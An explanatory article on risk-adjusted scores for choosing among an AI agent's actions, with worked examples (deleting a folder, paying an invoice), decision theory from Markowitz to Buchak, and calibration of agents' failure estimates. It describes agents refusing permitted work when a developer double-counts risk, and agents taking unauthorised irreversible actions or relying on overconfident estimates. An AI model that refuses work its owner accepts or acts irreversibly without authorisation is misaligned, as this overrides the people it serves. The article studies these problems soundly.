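# Risk-adjusted utility for choosing among an agent's actions

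## What is a risk-adjusted score for an action?

A risk-adjusted score is a number for comparing actions whose results are uncertain. It equals the action's average benefit minus penalties for the harm it may do and for any checking or asking that comes first, and sometimes an extra penalty for rare disasters. The decision maker picks the action with the highest score. Investors faced the problem of weighing benefit against risk early, because the portfolio with the highest expected return is often not the safest. Researchers have since applied the idea to language-model agents, programs in which a model chooses the next step, such as deleting a file, moving money or asking a person a question.

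Besides acting or not acting, such an agent can usually gather more information or ask someone first, both of which take time. A rule for choosing among these options has to compare a likely benefit, a small but certain delay and an unlikely disaster on one scale.

### Outcomes, utility and expected utility

Suppose an agent manages a company's server, which is running short of space, and finds an old folder that looks disposable. Its possible *actions* are to delete the folder, check it first, ask the folder's owner, or leave it alone. An *outcome* is a result that matters to someone, such as freed space or destroyed records. A *probability* is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how likely an outcome is. Here it can only be an estimate, because there are no repeated deletions of this folder from which to calculate how often each outcome occurs.

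Similar cases appear in *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark for whether language-model agents refrain from acting when they should. In some of its tasks, the agent finds a legal hold or a "DO NOT DELETE" tag partway through the work. The right response is to report it and halt or refuse the dangerous part.

Suppose a deletion has a 0.97 probability of being right, which is worth $100, a 0.029 probability of causing an error that costs $50, and a 0.001 probability of destroying records worth $20,000. *Preferences and Utility*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, calls such a list of outcomes, with probabilities that sum to 1, a *lottery*. An agent choosing an action under uncertainty is therefore choosing a lottery.

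A *utility* is a number for how much an outcome is worth to the person or organisation the agent acts for. The textbook gives the best possible outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. The utility of any other outcome is the probability p at which one would be indifferent between having that outcome for certain and taking a gamble that yields the best outcome with probability p and the worst with probability 1 − p. In the folder case, the best outcome is a gain of $100 and the worst is a loss of $20,000. An owner who values every dollar equally would be indifferent between leaving the folder alone and taking the gamble at p = 20,000/20,100, or about 0.995, so "nothing happens" has a utility of about 0.995 for that owner. Multiplying all utilities by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to each, doesn't change any ranking, so this owner can use dollars as utilities.

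*Expected utility* is the average of an action's utilities over its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

EU = p₁·u(o₁) + p₂·u(o₂) + … + pₖ·u(oₖ)

The textbook proves that anyone whose preferences over lotteries satisfy six axioms, including completeness and transitivity, ranks lotteries by this average. The proof doesn't require utility to be proportional to money, and for most people it isn't, because they prefer a guaranteed million dollars to a coin toss for two million or nothing. For simplicity, the folder example treats dollars as utilities.

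### Building the score

The score begins with E[B(a)], the expected benefit of action *a*. E is the probability-weighted average, and B is the benefit, which excludes losses from failure so that they aren't counted twice. Deleting the folder brings $100 with probability 0.97 and no benefit otherwise, so its expected benefit is 0.97 × $100 = $97.

The *failure loss* L(a) is the harm done when an action goes wrong, in the same unit as the benefit. The *expected loss* E[L(a)] is the average of that harm over all outcomes, including the many in which it is zero. With one kind of failure, expected loss is probability times severity. The folder example has two kinds of failure, so we add 0.029 × 50 = 1.45 for the ordinary error and 0.001 × 20,000 = 20 for the lost records to get 21.45. The score subtracts λ·E[L(a)], where the weight λ is the number of dollars of benefit needed to make up for one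 dollar of expected loss.

When λ is 1, the score is an ordinary average. Weighting +100, −50 and −20,000 by their probabilities gives 75.55, the same as 97 − 21.45. Separating the benefit from the losses is still useful because a check reduces losses and leaves the benefit mostly unchanged, so its effect is easier to see when losses are shown on their own. The agent may also have better evidence about one than the other. For example, it may have a fair idea of how valuable free disk space is but almost no idea how often folders like this one hold the only copy of something.

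The third term, η·T(L(a)), penalizes rare, severe losses. An expected loss of $21.45 could describe a deletion that always costs $21.45, which a firm can budget for, or one that is nearly always harmless but costs $20,000 once in a thousand times. The expected-loss term is the same for both. T is a *tail measure*, a number that depends on the size and probability of the worst few outcomes. A common choice is the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss over a stated worst fraction of cases, such as the worst 1%. A severe loss then counts twice in the score, once in the average and once in the tail, so setting η above zero implies a judgment that the average alone gives severe losses too little weight.

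Last comes μ·C(a), the price of precaution. C covers *verification cost*, meaning the money, time or computing spent on checking an action before carrying it out, and *interaction cost*, the burden on a person who has to answer a question or approve a request. The weight μ converts these into the unit of the benefit. The complete score is

S(a) = E[B(a)] − λ·E[L(a)] − η·T(L(a)) − μ·C(a)

Adding terms like this assumes that the value of one term does not depend on the level of another. Decision theorists call this additive independence, and the 2023 edition of the same textbook, *Foundations of Computational Agents*, describes it as often a poor assumption. Its example is a traveller for whom a flight and a hotel room on the same day have a utility of 100 together, while no other combination of the two exceeds 20. The assumption can also fail for the folder. If the disk fills up while the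 owner is at lunch, the wait also destroys part of the benefit, so a fixed penalty for asking is too small.

### The folder, worked through

The agent can also take one of two precautions. It can run a check that costs $8 and catches 90% of both kinds of failure, or ask the owner, which costs $30 and catches 99%. If a precaution catches a failure, the agent doesn't delete anything, and the outcome is worth 0. Both precautions let every correct deletion go ahead, a generous assumption that keeps the expected benefit at 97 in every case. In this example, λ and μ are both 1, and the tail term is left out.

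Deleting straight away scores 97 − 21.45 = 75.55.

If the agent checks first, it misses a tenth of the failures. The expected loss falls to 0.0029 × 50 + 0.0001 × 20,000 = 0.145 + 2 = 2.145, and the score is 97 − 2.145 − 8 = 86.855.

If the agent asks the owner, one in every hundred failures still happens. The expected loss is 0.00029 × 50 + 0.00001 × 20,000 = 0.0145 + 0.2 = 0.2145, and the score is 97 − 0.2145 − 30 = 66.7855.

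Leaving the folder alone brings no benefit, causes no loss and costs nothing.

| Action | Expected benefit | Expected loss | Cost of checking or asking | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 97 | 21.45 | 0 | 75.55 |
| Check first | 97 | 2.15 | 8 | 86.86 |
| Ask the owner | 97 | 0.21 | 30 | 66.79 |
| Decline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Checking is better than deleting by about $11, even though the agent would be right to delete 97 times in 100. The check removes $19.31 of expected loss for $8. Asking removes a further $1.93 but costs $22 more than the check, so it isn't worth the extra cost at these weights. Over nine-tenths of the expected loss from deleting comes from the one-in-a-thousand case. Without the valuable records, the expected loss would be $1.45, so an $8 check could not be worth its cost.

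The zero for declining is a choice of baseline, and it is correct only if a full disk does no harm. If the server would stop overnight, *abstention* (declining to carry out the action) does harm too, and its row should have a negative number.

### From portfolios to agents

The practice of weighing the average outcome against a measure of risk goes back to portfolio theory. In *Portfolio Selection*, Markowitz (1952) treated expected return as desirable and variance, the average squared distance of the return from its mean, as undesirable. Maximising expected return alone would put all the money into the security with the highest expected return, and would never favour a diversified portfolio over every undiversified one. Since investors do diversify, and sensibly, he rejected that rule both as a description of their behaviour and as advice.

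Markowitz's rule picks out a set of *efficient* portfolios, those with the least variance for a given expected return or more, and the most expected return for a given variance or less. The investor then chooses among the available combinations of expected return and variance, without subtracting one from the other. Maximising a score of expected return minus k times variance, for some positive k, also gives an efficient portfolio, because any portfolio that improved one without worsening the other would have scored higher. Here k plays the same role as λ and η in S(a).

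Variance is an awkward measure for the folder, though, because it counts unexpected gains as risk, whereas a failure loss counts only harm. A one-in-a-thousand chance of *finding* $20,000 would raise the variance almost as much as the chance of destroying $20,000. Markowitz was aware that mean and variance leave something out. An investor who looks only at those two, and dislikes variance, never takes an actuarially fair bet, but Markowitz noted that one who also cares about the third moment (the average *cubed* deviation, which distinguishes a long tail of gains from a long tail of losses) will take some of them. The Nobel Prize organisation's page *Harry M. Markowitz* describes his theory as originally normative for investment managers, meaning that it was advice on how they should invest.

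The penalty for bothering a person comes instead from research on user interfaces. Horvitz's 1999 paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* described LookOut, an assistant for Microsoft's Outlook mail program. LookOut estimated from an email's text the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It then did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar with its best guess filled in. Horvitz assigned a utility to each of four cases (the system acts or does not, the user wanted it or did not) and weighted them by the estimated probability. One of his design principles was to consider the downside of needlessly bothering the user before starting a dialogue. LookOut risked only an unwanted calendar window, but the server agent faces the same choice among acting, asking and waiting.

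Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards over many attempts, also developed a way to track harm separately from reward. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) describes safe reinforcement learning as a search for the behaviour with the highest return whose accumulated harm, called cost, stays within a limit. According to the paper, most methods apply that limit to the average cost per episode, or complete attempt at the task. The limit is a *risk budget*, which caps loss instead of deducting a penalty for it. A behaviour can stay within the limit on average and still be unsafe in its worst episodes, so Tetteh and Fleming also measure the average cost of the worst 10%.

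### Ranking, scrutiny and training

People use scores of this family for different jobs, and some of the terms change with the job.

One use of a risk-adjusted score is to rank the actions an agent might take next. *Agents' Last Doubt* (Liu, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes SURE-Act, a controller that scores up to four options at each turn: asking the user, searching, making a reversible change, and making an irreversible one. The score is the probability of finishing the task, minus weighted terms for interaction cost and for the probability of a critical error, defined as an irreversible action without the required authorisation. In the notation above, a finished task has a benefit of 1, a critical error has a loss of 1, and there is no tail term.

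A risk-adjusted score can also be used to set how much scrutiny a proposed action gets. Two tool calls may each have a 20% chance of being wrong, but one is a search that the agent can easily repeat and the other is a transfer that nobody can reverse. *CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses this contrast to argue that scrutiny should be proportional to the probability of an error times its consequence. Its rule chooses among six ways of handling a call, from running it directly to seeking approval or abstaining. The rule minimises the sum of the expected loss that remains after the precaution and weighted penalties for computing and interaction.

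That rule has no benefit term. When every option gets the task done, the benefit is constant, so minimising loss plus cost ranks the options in the same order as maximising S(a). This no longer holds when the agent can decline, because declining gives up the benefit. For the folder, loss plus cost comes to 21.45 for deleting, 10.15 for checking, 30.21 for asking and 0 for declining, so an agent that only minimised these numbers would never delete anything. Adding the lost benefit, 97 in this case, to the total for declining restores the original order. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026), which compares executing, verifying and abstaining for agents that rely on stored memories, includes a fixed loss for abstaining. In *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026), which deals with robots that receive spoken or written instructions, refusing a clear instruction also carries a fixed loss of 4 units,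 compared with 1 for asking about it and 20 for executing an unsafe instruction.

The last use of the score is in training. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to every situation the agent may meet, and a developer can train one to earn a high score over whole episodes. Nobody then computes S(a) when the agent acts, because the policy has already learned the trade-off between benefit and harm. This makes the choice of terms harder to revise. Someone who ranks proposals with a formula can change a weight and quickly recompute the scores, but changing it for a trained policy generally requires more training. Training also considers the accumulated loss from a long series of actions instead of the loss from one, and a chance of disaster that looks negligible in one step may not be negligible over a thousand.

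### What the formula leaves undecided

The formula specifies how to combine its inputs but very little about the inputs themselves. First, someone has to estimate the probabilities and losses. Suppose the chance of destroying valuable records were 1 in 5,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, with the difference going to correct deletions. Deleting would then score 91.63 and checking 88.54, so the agent should skip the check. Telling those two probabilities apart from experience would take many thousands of comparable deletions. An agent that has never seen this server before has none, so even a precise score can easily be based on a guess.

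The tail measure T is also unspecified. It could be an average over the worst 1% of cases, the worst 10%, or something else. For a loss that occurs once in a thousand times, the choice of fraction changes T a great deal. The folder scores above don't depend on this choice because η is set to 0 there.

The best option also depends on the weights. Raising λ from 1 to 12 makes asking the owner the best option, at 64.43 against 63.26 for the check, with every probability and dollar figure unchanged. Data about folders can't settle whether 1 or 12 is right, because λ expresses how much someone minds a loss. Derner's robot gate reflects this division by taking the probabilities from the language model and the losses from the operator. But it is not always obvious who the operator should be. *Foundations of Computational Agents* gives the example of a medical diagnosis program that a company sells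 to a doctor. The program's advice might reflect the values of the company, the doctor, the patient or whoever pays. Even a weight of 1 is a value judgement. Liu and colleagues set both of SURE-Act's weights to 1 when they compared it with other ways of selecting actions, which means that one unauthorised irreversible action cancels exactly one finished task.

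## Does expected utility already account for risk?

Expected utility already accounts for risk if a person's utilities are derived from her own choices among gambles. Those utilities reflect both how much she minds a bad outcome and how reluctant she is to gamble with it, so a further penalty for risk counts the same harm twice. This objection to risk-adjusted scores rests on a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. How strong the objection is depends on how the utilities in the score were obtained, and on one axiom that many people's choices violate.

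### The theorem and double counting

The theorem is about a person who ranks lotteries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists four axioms for her preferences. Completeness means she either prefers one of any two lotteries or is indifferent between them. Transitivity means if she likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then she likes X at least as much as Z. Continuity means if she ranks Y between X and Z, she is indifferent between Y and some mixture of X and Z. Independence means if she prefers X to Y, she also prefers a 30% chance of X to a 30% chance of Y, as long as the other 70% brings the same thing in both cases.

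Anyone who satisfies all four axioms ranks lotteries by expected utility, for some utility function. Continuity guarantees that every outcome has an indifference probability, like the one that served as the utility of "nothing happens" in the folder example. Independence lets her replace each outcome in a lottery with its corresponding chance of the best outcome without changing how much she likes the lottery. The lottery then reduces to a single chance of the best outcome, and that chance is its expected utility.

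Suppose an agent can pay an invoice early. Paying earns the firm a $100 discount with probability 0.999, but with probability 0.001 the invoice is fraudulent and the firm loses $20,000. The average gain is $99.90 − $20 = $79.90. The firm's owner dislikes large losses and would accept such a gamble only if the chance of the discount were at least 0.998, compared with about 0.995 for the folder's owner. If doing nothing has utility 0 and the discount has utility 100, the loss must have utility −49,900, because 0.998 × 100 − 0.002 × 49,900 = 0. The expected utility of paying is therefore 99.9 − 49.9 = 50.

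Now suppose a developer knows that the owner fears large losses and sets λ to 2.5 on top of these utilities. The score becomes 99.9 − 2.5 × 49.9 = −24.85, so the agent refuses to pay, even though the payment succeeds with probability 0.999 and the owner was willing to gamble at 0.998. The developer has overruled her by counting her fear twice, once in the utilities and again in λ.

The objection is much weaker if the numbers weren't derived from choices among gambles. Dollar amounts, hours of lost work and a model's severity ratings from 1 to 10 don't account for anyone's attitude to risk, so a penalty may be the first part of the score that does. SURE-Act's score uses numbers of this kind.

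### Curved utility and the certainty equivalent

An owner who satisfies the axioms can still be cautious about money, because her utility need not rise in proportion to it. If each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before, her utility function is *concave*, and the average utility of a gamble is lower than the utility of its average payout. Economists call such a person risk-averse. Her *certainty equivalent* for a gamble is the sure amount she likes as much as the gamble, and the *risk premium* is the average payout minus the certainty equivalent.

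Pratt (1964), in *Risk Aversion in the Small and in the Large*, related the risk premium to the curvature of the utility function. Take a gamble X with mean m and risk premium π. For a small premium, the utility of the certainty equivalent is about u(m) − π·u′(m), where u′ is the slope of the utility function. For small deviations from the mean, expected utility is about u(m) + ½·u″(m)·Var(X), where u″ is the rate at which the slope changes. The two must be equal, so

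certainty equivalent ≈ E[X] − (A/2)·Var(X), with A = −u″(m)/u′(m)

Markowitz's trade-off between mean and variance has a basis in expected utility, where the weight on variance is half the coefficient of absolute risk aversion, A.

The formula is exact when utility is exponential, u(x) = −exp(−A·x), and the outcomes are normally distributed. For a normal X with mean m and variance σ², the average of exp(−A·X) is exp(−A·m + A²σ²/2), and converting this back into money gives m − (A/2)σ². Exponential utility is a strong assumption, because a firm with $30,000 in the bank and one with $30 million would treat the invoice identically if they had the same A. *Monotone additive statistics* (2021) recounts that, under expected utility, a person has exponential utility if she never prefers less money to more and her choices among gambles don't depend on her wealth, with utility proportional to money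 as the limiting case A = 0.

The outcomes of an agent's actions are rarely normally distributed. The table compares the approximation with the exact certainty equivalent under exponential utility, for the invoice and for a coin toss that wins or loses $1,000. An A of 0.00008 roughly matches the owner above, who breaks even at a 0.998 chance of success.

| Gamble | A | Mean minus (A/2) × variance | Exact certainty equivalent |
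|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss for $1,000 | 0.00008 | −$40.00 | −$39.96 |
| Coin toss for $1,000 | 0.0002 | −$100.00 | −$99.34 |
| Pay the invoice | 0.00008 | $63.76 | $50.19 |
| Pay the invoice | 0.0002 | $39.54 | −$166.29 |

For the coin toss the approximation is excellent. For the invoice it is off by more than a quarter at the lower A and has the wrong sign at the higher A, so the agent would pay the invoice even though the owner would give up $166 to avoid the gamble. The invoice's variance is smaller than the coin toss's, though of the same order, so the size of the variance doesn't explain the error. At A = 0.0002, the exact calculation multiplies the probability of the $20,000 loss by e⁴, about 55, whereas an expansion that stops at the square multiplies it by only 1 + 4 + 8 = 13. A variance penalty is therefore a poor substitute for a curved utility when an agent might do rare, severe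 harm, and it is better to use the utility function itself if it is known.

### What the subtraction can mean

On the simplest reading, the subtraction just splits expected utility into two parts, as in the folder example. If λ = 1, there is no tail term, and everything is measured in units of utility, then S(a) is expected utility minus the utility lost to any precaution.

The penalty can also approximate a curved utility, as in Pratt's formula. *On the Theory of Risk-Aware Agents* (Nauman and Cygan, 2024) applies this idea to some reinforcement-learning algorithms that score actions pessimistically. These algorithms had done well in experiments, but their pessimism had no established theoretical justification. The paper shows that the algorithms' objectives can be interpreted as maximising an expected exponential utility, and hence a certainty equivalent.

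The penalty can also be a real departure from expected utility, in which the spread of outcomes matters in itself. In the 1950s, the economist Maurice Allais proposed a rule like this, which adds to expected utility a term that depends on the gamble's standard deviation and skewness (a measure of how lopsided it is). Riskiness can then be traded against expected utility.

A score that puts a fixed weight λ on expected loss is still an expected utility, however large λ is. E[B] − λ·E[L] equals E[B − λ·L], the average of a number attached to each outcome, so it satisfies all four axioms. Changing λ changes the value of the outcomes. Suppose an action is certain to bring in $100 and cause $60 of damage. With λ = 2 its score is −20, and the agent rejects a sure net gain of $40. No chance is involved, so λ can't represent an attitude to risk here. The result also depends on labelling, because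 the score becomes +40 if the developer counts the $60 as a reduced benefit instead of a loss.

Once benefit and loss are in the same unit, a weight other than 1 needs a reason. One possible reason is that the harm falls on people who get none of the benefit. Another is that dollars understate a loss that would close the firm, although a curved utility handles this better because it can raise the weight on a $20,000 loss while barely changing the weight on a $50 one. A developer may also suspect that the agent underestimates losses, but correcting the estimates would be cleaner. A correction built into λ looks like a preference and is likely to remain after the estimates improve.

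### Borch's objection to variance

A variance penalty can violate a much weaker requirement than independence, namely that an agent should not reject an option that is never worse than the alternative and sometimes better. Suppose option A pays $0, and option B pays $0 with probability 0.9 and $10 with probability 0.1. B has a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.1 × 10² − 1² = 9. With a weight of 0.2 on variance, B scores 1 − 0.2 × 9 = −0.8 and A scores 0, so the agent chooses A even though B never pays less.

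The Norwegian insurance theorist Karl Borch turned this kind of case into a general argument in 1969. Johnstone and Lindley (2013), in *Mean–Variance and Expected Utility*, illustrate it with someone who is indifferent between any gamble with mean 10 and variance 225 and any gamble with mean 20 and variance 625. (Subtracting 0.025 times the variance from the mean implies this, since both gambles then score 4.375.) A ticket that pays 25 or −5 with equal probability has the first mean and variance, and one that pays 45 or −5 with equal probability has the second, but nobody could reasonably be indifferent between them. Borch gave equations for constructing such a pair from any two different combinations of mean and variance, and concluded that curves of equally good combinations cannot exist.

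Johnstone and Lindley consider that conclusion too strong. Borch's pair shows that a person can't be indifferent between *all* gambles with the two combinations, but she could still be indifferent between some of them. For instance, if the available gambles are all normally distributed, they don't include his two-outcome tickets.

*Strictly monotone mean-variance preferences with applications to portfolio selection* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives a condition, from earlier work by Maccheroni and colleagues, under which a variance penalty is safe. If the weight on variance is θ/2, the score respects "never worse" among gambles in which no outcome exceeds the mean by more than 1/θ. In the example θ is 0.4, so the limit is 2.5, but B's prize exceeds the mean by 9. Maccheroni and colleagues' repair in effect caps high payoffs before scoring them. It caps B's prize at about 2.78, which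 gives B a score of 0.14 and puts it ahead of A. But it also gives a $10 prize and a $5 prize the same score. Wang and colleagues fix this by guaranteeing that an extra dollar in any outcome raises the score.

An exact exponential utility never has this problem, because it always rises with money. With A = 0.4, it values option B at about 26 cents. The penalty on failure losses in S(a) also avoids the problem, since B's prize counts toward the benefit and its failure loss is zero. Borch's objection is a good reason to measure harm separately from spread, but it has little to do with whether a penalty on harm is legitimate.

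### The case for departing from the theorem

The best-known challenge to independence is a pair of choices that Allais published in 1953. They are easiest to compare as lotteries with 100 tickets, one of which wins.

| | Tickets 1–10 | Ticket 11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | $5 million | $0 | $0 |
| Lottery 2 | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| Lottery 3 | $5 million | $0 | $1 million |
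| Lottery 4 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |

Most people prefer lottery 1 to lottery 2, and lottery 4 to lottery 3. No utilities can produce both preferences, because the first requires 0.10·u($5m) + 0.01·u($0) to be greater than 0.11·u($1m), and the second requires it to be smaller. In each pair, tickets 12–100 pay the same whichever lottery one picks, so by independence they shouldn't affect the choice. But they do affect it, apparently because lottery 4 is the only one with a certain payoff.

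The philosopher Lara Buchak has developed a theory that permits these choices, *risk-weighted expected utility*. It orders the outcomes from worst to best, starts with the worst utility, and adds each improvement weighted by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well:

REU = u₁ + r(p₂ + … + pₙ)·(u₂ − u₁) + … + r(pₙ)·(uₙ − uₙ₋₁)

If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², an uncertain improvement gets a weight smaller than its probability. With this second function, and utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for $0, $1 million and $5 million, lottery 1 scores 0.02 against 0.0121 for lottery 2, and lottery 4 scores 1 against 0.9901 for lottery 3. Most people also choose lotteries 1 and 4.

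With the same r, and dollars as utilities, paying the invoice is worth −20,000 + 0.999² × 20,100 = $59.82, compared with an ordinary average of $79.90. A score with λ = 2 gives $59.90, so the two rules barely differ here. They differ more when failure is common. Setting λ = 2 doubles the weight of a loss whatever its probability, while Buchak's rule with r(p) = p² gives a loss of probability q a weight of 2q − q², which is nearly double q for a one-in-a-thousand loss but only one and a half times q for an even chance.

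Other theories distort the probabilities directly. *When Information is Worth the Risk* (Srivastava, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) does this for a robot that explores hazardous ground. The robot scores each path by the value of the information along it minus a weight times w(R), where R is the probability that the robot is destroyed and w(p) = exp[−(−ln p)^α]. With α = 1, w(R) is just R and the penalty is an ordinary expected loss. With α = 0.7, a probability of 0.001 counts as about 0.021, and a probability of 0.5 counts as about 0.46. The distortion affects only the ranking of paths. The robot still updates its beliefs about hazards with undistorted probabilities, so its caution does not bias its map of them.

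Another argument against expected utility comes from small bets. Many people would refuse a coin toss that loses $100 or wins $110. In 2000 the economist Matthew Rabin proved that if an expected-utility maximiser with concave utility refuses this bet at every level of wealth, she must also refuse a coin toss that loses $1,000 or wins any amount. Exponential utility shows why. She rejects the small bet only if A is at least about 0.00091. If we measure wealth from its present level, her utility is now −1, and no gain can raise it above 0. Even at the smallest such A, losing $1,000 would lower it to −e^0.91, or about −2.48. The large bet's expected utility is therefore at most half of −2.48, or −1.24, however large the prize, which is less than the −1 she gets by refusing.

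A utility function curved enough to explain caution over $100 implies absurd caution over $1,000. A developer who wants an agent to be noticeably careful over each of many small decisions therefore can't easily justify that caution by the owner's declining marginal utility of wealth. But Rabin's theorem is weaker support for rival theories than it looks, because Safra and Segal (2008), in *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories*, showed that similar arguments apply to general theories outside expected utility. Cox and Sadiraj replied, as Schechter (2006) recounts in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory*, that the problem arises for utility defined over total wealth but not for utility defined over income. However, defining utility over income means that the same final wealth can have different utilities depending on a person's starting wealth.

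### The replies: independence, sure loss and free information

Defenders of expected utility find independence compelling on reflection because only one ticket wins, and if it is one of tickets 12–100, the choice within each pair makes no difference. Leonard Savage, who gave expected utility its best-known foundation in terms of subjective probability, first made Allais's choices. When he noticed the conflict, he reversed one of them and regarded this as correcting an error. Many people keep both choices even after the conflict is explained to them.

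A less intuitive but more forceful reply concerns choices in sequence. Someone who follows Buchak's rule with the numbers above prefers lottery 4 to lottery 3, so if she owns lottery 3, she pays a small fee to exchange it for lottery 4. She then learns whether the winning ticket is one of the first eleven. If it isn't, she receives $1 million, as she would have with lottery 3. If it is, she now chooses between a sure $1 million, worth 1, and a 10/11 chance of $5 million, worth 2 × (10/11)² ≈ 1.65, so she pays a second fee to switch to the 10/11 chance. Whichever ticket wins, she gets what lottery 3 would have paid, less one or two fees.

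She could avoid this loss by foreseeing the second exchange and declining the first, or by resolving in advance to keep the $1 million. But if she foresees the switch, she would prefer not to hear about the first eleven tickets, and might pay to avoid hearing, because the news would lead her to choose something she now ranks lower. An expected-utility maximiser never has a reason to refuse free information of this kind. A rule that can reject a free check is awkward for an agent whose options include checking first. If she instead sticks to her resolution, she has to turn down an option she prefers at the time. The encyclopedia entry cites a 1988 proof by Peter Hammond that anyone who departs from expected utility will either be inconsistent over time or fail to judge choices purely by their consequences. Some of Buchak's allies accept the second possibility and deny that it is irrational.

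One can also keep the theorem and redescribe the outcomes. Getting nothing from lottery 3 means having given up a sure million, so perhaps the outcome is "$0 and regret", with a lower utility than plain $0. Allais's choices then violate no axiom. But if we can redescribe outcomes whenever a choice violates the axioms, the axioms no longer rule out any choice.

### What a risk term has to assume

Much of the disagreement is about what utility means. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, compare a coin toss that wins 10 units of utility or loses 1 with one that wins 1,000,010 or loses 1,000,001. Both average 4.5. They argue that nearly everyone would treat these as very different bets. On von Neumann and Morgenstern's definition, utilities are whatever numbers make the averages match a person's choices, so anyone who refuses the larger bet has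 misreported her utilities. Someone who thinks that utility measures how good an outcome is, apart from any gamble, can accept the numbers and still refuse the bet. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't settle which definition to use.

If a person accepts the four axioms and her utilities come from her choices among gambles, expected utility already accounts for her attitude to risk, so she has no reason to add a separate risk penalty. Many people violate the axioms in Allais's choice problems, but this is evidence about behaviour and only indirectly about rationality. Buchak's theory replaces independence with weaker conditions and still has a representation theorem, so departing from expected utility need not be arbitrary. The sequential arguments show the disadvantages of departing from it over a series of choices.

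The expected-loss term in S(a) is compatible with expected utility at any λ, provided that λ reflects the value of the outcomes and doesn't repeat a judgement already in the utilities. The tail term is harder to reconcile, because a loss's contribution to an average over the worst 1% depends on what else could happen, as well as on its own size and probability. A developer who sets η above zero can defend the tail term as a rough approximation of a steeply curved utility, and can then check it against the exact utility. Otherwise the developer is departing from expected utility, and should expect the agent's preferences among plans to change in some cases as information arrives.

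## How well can an agent estimate its chance of failure?

A language-model agent can easily state a probability that it will fail. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, these estimates were often too optimistic, and models often ignored them when deciding what to do. A developer can correct the estimates using a record of past outcomes, but such a record contains many minor failures and few of the rare, severe ones that affect S(a) most. Choosing the highest-scoring action adds another error, since an action may score highest only because the agent underestimated its risk.

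### From a confidence score to a probability

A developer can score an action's chance of failure by asking the agent for a percentage, by running the model several times and measuring how much its answers disagree, or by using the probabilities that the model assigns to its own words. The score should rise with the chance of failure, but it is not necessarily a probability. An estimate is *calibrated* if stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that one in ten of the actions given a 10% chance of failure actually fails.

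Checking the agent's estimates requires *held-out outcomes*, the results of past actions that were not used to build the score. Suppose a developer has 500 of these outcomes and sorts them by the agent's stated chance of failure.

| Stated chance of failure | Actions | Failures | Observed rate | After isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 200 | 10 | 5% | 5% |
| 5% | 100 | 12 | 12% | 10% |
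| 10% | 100 | 8 | 8% | 10% |
| 30% | 100 | 40 | 40% | 40% |

*Isotonic regression* replaces the stated risks with the values that best fit the outcomes, while never giving a higher stated risk a lower corrected value. Here, actions with a stated risk of 5% failed more often than those with a stated risk of 10%, so the method merges the two groups and assigns both their combined failure rate, 20 in 200.

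*Temperature scaling* is a simpler correction with one adjustable number, the temperature. It converts a probability p into log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), divides by the temperature and converts back. The developer picks the temperature that makes the held-out outcomes most likely. A temperature of 1.5 turns 2% into about 7% and 30% into about 36%. Fitting one number takes fewer outcomes than fitting a whole curve, but temperature scaling can only move all estimates toward 50% or all away from it.

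The *expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap between stated and observed rates, weighted by the number of actions in each group. For the raw estimates above, the ECE is 0.4 × 3 + 0.2 × 7 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 5 percentage points. After isotonic regression, it is zero on these 500 actions, but only because the method fitted the curve to them. A fair test requires outcomes that were not used to fit the curve.

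A low ECE doesn't make an estimate useful. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) notes that a forecaster who always states the overall failure rate is perfectly calibrated. In the example, that forecaster would say 14% for every action, which doesn't help the agent choose between them. This problem shows up in the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecast and the result, counting a failure as 1 and anything else as 0. Lower is better. The constant forecast scores 0.120, the raw estimates 0.106 and the corrected ones 0.103, so even the raw estimates score better than the constant forecast, although their ECE is worse.

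Records of outcomes also have gaps if the agent already uses the score to decide when to stop. For example, if it asks for approval when the estimated risk is above 20% and the person refuses, nobody finds out whether the action would have failed. Lin and colleagues recommend switching off controls like this during evaluation or correcting for the selection bias. Switching them off is only sensible in a simulation if the actions are irreversible.

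### Small errors on large losses

The score multiplies any error in a probability by the severity of the loss. In the folder example, an error of 0.001 in the probability of the ordinary $50 loss changes the expected loss by 5 cents. The same error for the $20,000 loss changes it by $20, which is more than the $11 gap between deleting straight away and checking first. An agent that put the chance of the $20,000 loss at zero instead of 0.001 could still have an ECE of 0.001, which would normally be considered excellent.

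Average calibration can hide much larger errors than that. Suppose an agent gives each of 1,000 actions a 2% chance of failure, and 20 of them fail, so its calibration is perfect on average. Of these actions, 990 were routine edits, of which 15 failed, and ten were irreversible transfers of $20,000, of which five failed. The agent would have estimated the expected loss of each transfer at $400, but the observed failure rate implies $10,000.

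One remedy is to calibrate failure estimates for severe actions separately, but ten transfers are too few to do this well. The developer can pool similar transfers from many deployments, but then has to judge how similar they are. For even rarer losses, counting failures doesn't work, and the developer has to use a statistical model of the tail of the loss distribution.

### Severity and reversibility

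Severity also needs an estimate, which is harder to check because most of the severe losses an agent could cause never happen. The operator can set a loss for each type of action in advance, as in Derner's robot gate. An organisation could base these figures on repair bills, past incidents or insured values. The figures are crude, since one folder may be worth a thousand times as much as another, but the agent can't change them during a task.

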